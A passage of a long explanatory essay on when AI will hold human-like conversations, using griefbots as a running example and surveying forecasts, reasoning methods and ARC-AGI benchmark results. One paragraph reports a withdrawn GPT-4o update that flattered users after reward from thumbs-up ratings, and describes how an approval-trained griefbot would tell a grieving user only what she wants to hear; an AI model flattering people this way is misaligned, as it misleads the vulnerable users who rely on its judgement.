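But stronger models still fail in odd places, a pattern Mitchell calls "jagged intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and no sceptic about AI's future, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". We can safely assume that a person who can solve hard mathematical problems can also solve easy ones, but we can't assume this about a language model. So even if a griefbot gives the daughter excellent advice about her colleague, she has little reason to trust what it says about her grandmother. Outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on also struggle to tell how new a question is to it, which is one reason researchers build puzzles meant to be unfamiliar, such as ARC-AGI.

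The rare-case argument is therefore a good reason to expect surprising failures from present systems, but we can't use it to predict how long those failures will last.

### Experience that nobody writes down

LeCun's main argument is that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because they learn from text. He argues that acting sensibly in a new situation requires a world model, which takes the state of the world at one moment and a possible action and predicts the state that follows. With one, a person can imagine an action, predict what it would lead to, and choose accordingly. Most of what goes into a world model, he says, never appears in text. People build theirs by watching and acting. Eight-month-old babies in high chairs throw one toy after another on the floor and watch them fall. By ten months they have learned that things fall, so a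 helium balloon fascinates them.

He supports this with a comparison reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. All the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has already taken in about as much through vision alone. Four years at twelve waking hours a day is about 63 million seconds, so the child would have to take in roughly 1.6 million bytes a second.

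However, the number of bytes in a dataset is a poor measure of how much a system can learn from it. An hour of video of an empty corridor takes up far more space than an encyclopaedia article about corridors, but most of the video is repetition. Text is unusually rich because people wrote it to pass on what they had found out. Mitchell, who shares many of LeCun's doubts, accepts that language on this scale captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. Sutskever went further in 2023, arguing that a network has to learn about people and "their hopes, dreams, and motivations" to predict their words accurately. (Whether words alone can give a system any grasp of meaning is a separate dispute.) Developers also no longer rely on text alone. LeCun replies that turning images into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text, and mixing them with words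 still misses most of what makes the physical world work.

His best evidence is that no machine can do the physical things a ten-year-old or even a house cat can do. Brooks likewise notes that by the age of four, children can walk into a house they have never seen, open doors with unfamiliar handles and find their way up and down the stairs. He knew of no laboratory robot of a kind suited to homes that could get around a cluttered house and handle even a single step.

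Most of this has little bearing on griefbots. The daughter who asks about her grandmother doesn't need physical help, and letters, novels and advice columns contain a great deal about guilt, duty and bereavement. They leave some things out, such as how a particular silence at dinner felt, but people who write about their families describe social life in far more detail than physical skills such as turning a door handle. The missing-experience argument therefore gives more reason to expect a long wait for machines that do all human work than for programs that talk well. The HLMI surveys count jobs such as plumbing and roofing, which Mitchell told Science Friday are left out when people define AGI by cognitive tasks.

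LeCun also has not yet shown that his alternative works better. FutureSearch gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

### From demonstration to dependable use

A system can succeed in a demonstration by working a few times in conditions its makers chose, but ordinary use requires it to work almost every time in whatever conditions arise. Suppose a griefbot gives a sensible reply 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting through a ten-reply demonstration without a mistake is about 90% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), but over a hundred replies that chance falls to about 37%. To bring it back to 90%, the developers would have to cut the error rate to one in a thousand.

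Sceptics argue from this that dependability in open settings takes far longer to achieve than an impressive demonstration. They say chatbots have only recently reached the stage of impressive demonstrations, so dependable, human-like responses to new situations are probably decades away.

Self-driving cars are the usual precedent. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Twenty years later, a driverless vehicle race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, convinced many people that such cars were practical. In 2012 Brooks rode along a Californian highway in a forerunner of the cars now run by Waymo, Google's sister company. Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026. It stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. By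 August 2026 it had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

These taxis also depend on people. Staff at a control centre can instruct a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm the decision. The company said the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and waiting cars added to the congestion. The designers had foreseen dark signals but had not prepared for so many at once.

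Most of this account comes from Brooks, a long-standing critic of the industry, although the explanation of the power cut is Waymo's. LeCun similarly says there is still no Level 5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

A reader of Brooks's blog asked whether such cycles are getting shorter. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all of his examples. His warning against wishful thinking is fair, but the reader had asked about the pace of progress, which people can measure. There are also reasons to expect chatbots to improve faster than cars. A developer can test a chatbot on millions of conversations without endangering anyone on the road and can send an improved version to every user at once. Brooks accepts that software costs nothing to copy but says that it still typically takes twenty years or more to spread,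 because businesses are slow to change how they work. His point is about adoption, though, and many mourners already use general chatbots.

The precedent also doesn't give a precise date. The taxis of 2026 came 39 years after the Munich talk and 19 years after the DARPA race. Adding the same delays to 2022, when ChatGPT launched, gives 2061 and 2041. Even the later date is ten years before 2071, although a critic could reply that self-driving cars have not fully arrived either.

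Griefbots lack a source of help that driverless taxis have, which supports the sceptics. If a taxi's software can't handle a dark traffic light, someone at the control centre who knows the rules can step in. But nobody can tell a griefbot what a dead man would have thought about the lockdown, except perhaps the user who asked.

### Sixty years of failed forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". That had not happened by 1985. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Mitchell notes that ten years later there is a serious shortage of radiologists.

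Sceptics argue from this record that we should discount today's short forecasts. Earlier researchers saw machines succeed at tasks that people find difficult and inferred that the rest would soon follow. They were wrong, and today's forecasters are making much the same inference from similar evidence. Mitchell explains the mistake with an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. She adds that a job is more than a list of separate tasks. AI systems can beat doctors on standard sets of medical images, so Hinton was partly right about the task, but radiologists also deal with whatever else comes up in a hospital. Current forecasts will be tested in the same way. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do, a period that ends in January 2027.

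The record of failed forecasts is hard to treat as evidence of a long wait, because until human-level AI exists, every forecast that it would exist by now must be wrong, whether it is one year away or two hundred. The record does show that confident experts can be badly mistaken, but they have erred in both directions. Mitchell says she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve what it has. Brooks predicted in 2018 that AI's next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but had no idea it would be the language model.

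The history can still provide a starting point. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which launched the field, and have not yet succeeded. A forecaster who knew only this could use a simple rule that puts the chance of success within the next t years, after T years without it, at t / (T + t). With T = 70, the chance of success by 2071 is 45/115, or 39%, and it does not reach 50% until 2096. By this rule, the fifty-year view is, if anything, slightly too early.

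But the rule does not account for progress, and would give the same forecast if AI had not improved since 1956. A forecaster who also knows what AI systems have learned to do since 2021 should choose an earlier date. How much earlier depends on whether the systems have learned to handle new situations or only a wider range of familiar ones.

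## The case that it is near

Supporters of the near-term view think that AI systems already cope with many new situations, and that a few more years of work will fix most of the remaining failures. The best-known supporters lead or work for AI companies, so they gain when investors and customers believe them. They also mean different things by "AGI" in their forecasts, and some of those things are much harder than saying something sensible to a grieving daughter.

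### The forecasts

Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, is forecasting the target closest to Roy-Chowdhury's. He calls it minimal AGI, meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he said such an agent would no longer fail at mental tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person. He guessed it was about two years away, though it might be one or five. Full AGI, which would match the most extraordinary human minds, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

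Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI first attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two looking for any other mental task that people can typically do but the AI can't, and may look inside the system for clues. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, draws on psychology and neuroscience for a framework that compares AI systems with human cognitive abilities.

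At the end of 2011, Legg already expected human-level AI in about 2028. For years the prevailing belief was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it came at all, as ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) recalls. Legg had recently co-founded a startup whose aim was AGI, so he had a stake in the question, but he made the forecast long before he had chatbots to sell. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, and he thought executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were premature in claiming that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 25 November, amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, he moved his forecast earlier.

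Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has shortened his forecast much faster. He chairs Google DeepMind, is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In December 2025 and January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. By May he was saying around 2030, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. The latest date in his range moved about seven years closer in nine months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his confidence to progress in agents. It also reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously.

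Hassabis defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the greatest creativity. As a test, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Almost nobody could pass that test, but most people can comfort a friend, so if his October date is right, human-like conversation should come sooner. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, doubts the date. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he points out that Hassabis used this demanding definition in January to explain why current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Marcus finds the January reasoning convincing and expects no AGI this decade.

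Dario Amodei of Anthropic has kept to roughly the same date. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive in one to two years, Fortune (2026) reports. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work for days without supervision, and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center". The next month, he repeated the date to Dwarkesh Patel and gave a 90% chance of such AI arriving within ten years.

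Anthropic sells AI models, so Amodei has an obvious interest in this forecast. But he doesn't spend as though revenue were equally certain. According to Fortune, he told Patel that he was less sure when revenue would follow, and that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that sells no AI, concentrates on a different milestone. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the first big step is a superhuman coder, a system that does the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. Automated researchers come next and speed up everything else. The group chose 2027 as a plausible year for the story, though several of its members expected the step later. A superhuman coder could still be clumsy with the bereaved, and it would bring human-like conversation closer only if the research it sped up also improved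 social judgement.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023, as he left Google, that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. Within days he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

One of his reasons was that large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples, which researchers had long regarded as a special strength of people. He also argued that digital minds can share knowledge faster than people, who have to explain what they know in words. Identical copies of a model can each study different data and then combine the changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that every copy gains what the others learned.

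This partly answers the argument from rare cases. A person may never meet an event that comes up once in a million conversations, but a company whose chatbot holds ten million conversations daily will see it about ten times a day. However, developers mostly have to wait for the next round of training to use what they have seen, and Legg describes present models as relatively static once training ends. At least one of Hinton's short-term forecasts, about radiologists, has also held up poorly, although he no longer had a job at an AI company to protect when he made the present forecast.

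François Chollet's change of mind is more striking because he used to make nearly the same complaint as Roy-Chowdhury. He defined intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles around that definition because a program can score well on familiar tasks by using memorised patterns. For years language models did very badly on the puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did well on the first version of them, and Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In 2025 he said that his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

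Chollet named the missing ability in advance and changed his mind when a system showed some of it, so his shift is better evidence than most. He too has a commercial interest, having co-founded Ndea, a startup pursuing AGI by a different method. That gives him a reason to say AGI is achievable, but little reason to overstate what his competitors' language models can do.

### How a model can go beyond its training

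Suppose the daughter asks a griefbot her question about the lockdown, and its model was trained only on text from 2019 or earlier. Developers have four main ways to help the model answer such a question.

**Examples in the prompt.** A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but each reply depends on all the text before it, so new information in the conversation changes the reply. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues made up the word "farduddle". Their prompt to GPT-3 said that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, then asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 could not have memorised the made-up word's use, but it produced a sentence about an excited little sister.

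The daughter does something similar when she explains the lockdown in her question. The griefbot's builder can also add letters in which her father gave advice on other dilemmas. If her father repeatedly asked what a person could have known at the time, the model can apply the same question to the lockdown. But a few letters are consistent with many patterns, so the model may extend the wrong one.

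**Reasoning at length.** A model can write out intermediate steps before its reply. Each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next, so it can solve a problem in small steps instead of all at once. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM model solved 57% of school mathematics problems when the examples in its prompt included intermediate steps, up from 18% without them.

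Legg compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", which is slow, deliberate thought as opposed to gut reaction. In 2024 he said at the SXSW festival that models still lacked it, according to ITPro Today, but by the end of 2025 he was describing models that reasoned through ethical questions. In the daughter's case, a model might reason that the law forbade the visit, that a visitor could have infected other residents, and that nobody could have told her how little time was left. It might then check its draft for opinions her father never expressed. Legg cautions that developers have to verify that the written reasoning reflects what actually produces the answer.

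**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** Here the model practises on problems whose answers a program can mark. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, the model attempts the same problem several times. Attempt i gets a reward r_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training program calculates

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where m is the average reward for the group of attempts and s is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive A_i more likely and the text of the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

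DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 learned to write longer reasoning and revisit its own steps without being given examples. Supporters of the near-term view hope that such habits carry over to other subjects. The griefbot might, for instance, notice that the answer depends on when the ban began and check the date. But nobody can write a program that checks whether a reply is what her father would have said.

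**Tools and memory.** A model can write a search request, and other software can run the search and add the results to the prompt. The griefbot could look up the care home rules that applied in the week the grandmother died, even though its training stopped in 2019. Software can also save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If the daughter mentions in March that she waved to her grandmother through a window, the griefbot can take account of it in June.

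Saved notes are a weak substitute for learning, because the model stays the same. Hassabis said in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Legg suggests storing new information in something like human episodic memory and then gradually training it into the model. Over several years, a griefbot built this way might get better at helping the daughter, as an old friend would.

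### Whether it has already happened

Some people think chatbots already have the ability Roy-Chowdhury found missing in 2021, which is to give replies that are both entirely new and reasonable. Testing this requires a situation that few people have written about, and too much has now been written about the lockdown. Suppose the daughter's brother has made his own griefbot of their father from different letters, and it tells him to sell the family house while hers tells her to keep it. A current chatbot would probably say, much as a sensible friend would, that both programs are guessing, that neither can settle what their father wanted, and that she should talk to her brother.

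In an experiment for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. This comes close to the question put to Roy-Chowdhury, which was when nobody would be able to tell a chatbot from a real person. But five minutes is short, and a program can seem human while giving bad advice.

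The claim is largely right for ordinary conversation, if it means that chatbots usually give reasonable answers to questions nobody has asked before. But that isn't enough for Legg's minimal AGI, which a single surprising failure rules out. Changing an airline ticket also takes more than conversation. The program has to find the booking, apply the fare rules and make the change, and a mistake can make someone miss a flight.

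### Success where answers can be checked

The most impressive recent results come from fields where a computer can check the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The problem, posed in 1859, is about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines long in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified it the next day.

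Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, concluded that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", as Zvi quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, went much further, arguing that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from outperforming the best people everywhere and that the remaining hurdles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*.

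Critics can accept Yudkowsky's claim and reject Wang's, because nobody can definitively test a reply to the daughter. Even in science, results are harder to settle without a checker. Five days after the Riemann proof, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Two days later it was still unverified and contested, VentureBeat reports. Even with Lean, readers must judge whether the formal statements match the mathematical claims. Anthropic released another Lean-checked proof that month, and only AI readers had made that judgment, according to the accompanying paper.

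When no program can check an answer, developers often reward a model for replies that people like, which can teach it to please. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The daughter badly wants to hear that she did right, and a griefbot trained on her approval would tell her so regardless of the circumstances or what her father believed.

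Legg thinks that careful reasoning can help here too. For example, a system that thinks through the consequences can work out why the rule against lying is wrong when a lie would save someone from a killer. He expects that AI could in principle become more ethical than people, since it could apply its principles more consistently. But consistency only helps once someone has chosen the principles, and Legg accepts that there is no single human ethics.

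The objection probably matters less for conversation than for the more ambitious forecasts. Language models learned most of their social skill from the vast amount that people have written about one another, well before developers began training them intensively on mathematics and code. The Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence that griefbots will soon show better judgement, but the lack of a checker for consolation doesn't rule out improvement.

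### Uneven performance

Supporters of the near-term view admit that present systems are uneven. Legg said in December 2025 that a model could recognise a red car and a blue car in a picture but might struggle to say which was bigger when the larger one was further away. It could also miscount the lines that meet at one point in a diagram. Hassabis, like Mitchell, calls present systems "jagged", and says they can fail at something elementary when a question is worded slightly differently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. A griefbot with this flaw might forgive a daughter one evening and blame her on another because she asked about her grandmother in different words.

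Legg sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing these failures. He thinks some need more data of particular kinds, such as pictures that demand reasoning about distance, and others need new algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the launch essay of the institute, a forum that Legg and Hassabis help to direct, likewise predicts that the remaining gaps will close "soon". Hassabis was more cautious in January. He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, but he was sure that large models would be a key component, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

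Legg also concedes that there is "quite a long tail" of things AI systems still do worse than people, which is close to the sceptics' argument about rare cases. A date around 2028 is plausible if one advance, such as continual learning, removes many of these weaknesses at once. But if most need separate fixes, the date depends on how many weaknesses there are, and nobody has counted them.

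## What tests on unfamiliar problems show

To test whether AI systems have learned to handle new situations or only a wider range of familiar ones, researchers give them problems that were not in their training data and compare their answers with people's. Most of these tests use abstract puzzles, because new ones are easy to invent and a computer can mark the answers. Responses to situations like the death of the daughter's grandmother are much harder to mark.

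### What a fair test needs

If a test has been online for a year, developers may have trained a model on its questions and answers without meaning to. Researchers therefore write fresh problems or keep a set secret, though anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the problems to the company's servers. Researchers can also change one detail of a well-known problem. If people solve both versions but a system solves only the original, the system was probably relying on memory.

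A fair test also needs scores from people, and the way researchers report them can mislead. Suppose ten people attempt the same 100 puzzles. Each person solves 60, and some but not all of them solve any given puzzle. The researchers can truthfully say that people solve 100% of the puzzles, even though a program that solves 80 would beat every person who took the test.

A model's output sometimes shows that test material leaked into its training data. In Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, a language model receives each coloured grid as rows of digits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 matched each digit to the right colour in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model must have learned the colour code in training, so the format was not new to it, but this doesn't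 prove that it had seen the answers.

### A small puzzle

An ARC-AGI puzzle has a few examples of a grid before and after some change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to another grid. Here is a simple one in the same style, where 0 is an empty square and the other digits are colours:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0    0 0 0     0 4 0    0 0 0     0 6 0    ? ? ?
0 0 3 →  0 0 0     0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 7 0 →  ? ? ?
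0 0 0    2 0 3     5 0 0    5 4 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Both examples fit the rule "move every colour to the bottom row". That rule fails in the test grid because the 6 and the 7 would need the same square. Most people will have thought of falling objects, so they let the 7 land on the bottom row and the 6 on top of it. The examples never showed one colour on top of another, so the solver has to choose a rule that extends sensibly to a new case.

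Real puzzles are larger and harder. Their grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours, and each puzzle has a different rule and typically two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

### Three versions, each beaten faster

Chollet published the first version of his ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's o3, the model that impressed Chollet, scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on about three-quarters of the public practice puzzles.

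ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that often combine several rules. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, but the average tester solved about 60%. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and the best score ARC Prize listed a few weeks later was 8.6%. By December the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and a system that the startup Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, according to ARC Prize (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

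Such scores no longer require a large company's models. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that work without internet access. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, built her system from open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

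The third version is closer to real life because the solver has to find the information. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of small video games without instructions. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested 458 people on 135 games, and people could solve all of them.

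The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player uses, as well as on whether the player wins. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. At launch, h came from the second-best of ten human players, The Decoder reported, which is a demanding standard.

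When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another. Its successor, GPT-6.2, scored 100% in November.

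The biggest surprise was how few actions Astra needed. The foundation had expected that even an AI that could win the games would need many more actions than people, because it would have to explore more. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the more favourable conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, which control moved what, and what it planned to do next. A program that only repeated memorised routines could not have done this in a game whose rules it had to discover.

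### The same model with a different memory

Astra's two scores come from the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, what it remembers between requests and how it handles long conversations, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model writes notes after each move and carries forward only those notes. The other harness uses features that the model's maker offers to all its customers. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long.

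| Model | Standard harness | Maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard-harness scores for Argon, GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness, but the page's figures for the other three recent models match the scores those models got with their makers' features. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so OpenAI's own baseline was probably nearer 13%, and the two GPT-5.6 figures may not come from the same set of games.

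The gap is good evidence that forgetting caused many of the failures. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the harness kept its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would do badly too. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the harness that keeps a model's reasoning arguably allows a fairer comparison with them.

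The extra software doesn't contain the answers either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general features available to every customer. The Decoder also reported a result from around the launch that shows why this distinction matters. One model in a custom harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

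The lower scores still matter, because a capable adult could probably learn to write better notes. Astra's results in the standard harness were also erratic, at 35.2% with no extended reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the maximum. When it kept its memory, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

A griefbot's builder faces the same choice. If the daughter comes back after a month, the program may have only a short summary of what she said about the care home. It could then give a worse answer than it did the first time, even though the model has not changed. A test score from one harness is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will work in a product that uses another.

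### Practice on similar puzzles

A developer can train a model on thousands of ARC-AGI-style puzzles without seeing the secret ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, finished development after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic could have paid people to record how they solved similar games, then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. This is only a plausible guess, because the company hasn't explained Opus 5's gain.

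Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, gives it some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks training on one genre of puzzle would produce this pattern, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

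A model with a very narrow ability can score highly on these puzzles after specialised training. Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on nothing but ARC data. It could not hold a conversation, but it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. That is roughly the share of the private puzzles that o3 solved within its cost limit. On ARC-AGI-2, Cognizant's model solved about 17%.

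Recent smaller models show the same pattern. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. DeepSeek's October model scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Memory may explain some of the gap, but whatever these models had learned about finding rules in grids helped little when they had to discover the rules by playing.

The best systems start near zero on each new version of ARC Prize's test and catch up after developers have seen it. This doesn't prove that models have no general ability, because the low first scores are partly a result of ARC Prize choosing puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current AI. A test built to find people's weaknesses could make people look just as bad.

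It is also fair for an AI to have practised, since the people in the study had spent their lives handling objects and many had presumably played video games. A practised chess player who wins from a position nobody has ever reached has still dealt with something new. But practice makes success on one kind of new problem weaker evidence of ability on other kinds. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar grid game, weaker evidence that it can work out unfamiliar software, and very little evidence about how it would respond to a family quarrel.

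### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Psychologists had an earlier version of this argument, about letter strings. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on many such problems, along with number grids and analogies between stories, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most of them. Because it had not been trained specifically for these tasks, the researchers concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from learning to predict text.

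Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the ordinary alphabet made letter-string problems too easy for language models. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they shuffled some of the letters or replaced them with symbols. For example, if b and u trade places, the alphabet runs a, u, c, d and later s, t, b, v. If auc changes to aud, then stb should change to stv, because v now follows b. A model that still uses the ordinary alphabet will output stc.

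People's scores stayed high on the shuffled alphabets, while those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet. The models mostly answered correctly, so their lower scores weren't simply due to a failure to follow the instructions. Damian Hodel and Jevin West also reported failures with altered alphabets.

Webb and his colleagues replied that the new problems also tested counting, because a solver has to count positions to move through a shuffled alphabet. Language models of the time were bad at this. When the team used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to track positions, the model solved the altered problems about as well as people did. On this account, the model could already identify the analogy but couldn't count well enough to apply it.

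The reply reasonably explains the failures on problems that need counting, but it doesn't fully explain why models that could name the next letter failed to use it in an analogy. A later study by Lewis and Mitchell had mixed results. On simple letter strings, the models clearly did worse when the alphabet was changed, but on more complex ones both people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet. One of the two changes to the number grids hurt the models' performance. In the story problems, the order of the possible answers affected the models but not the people.

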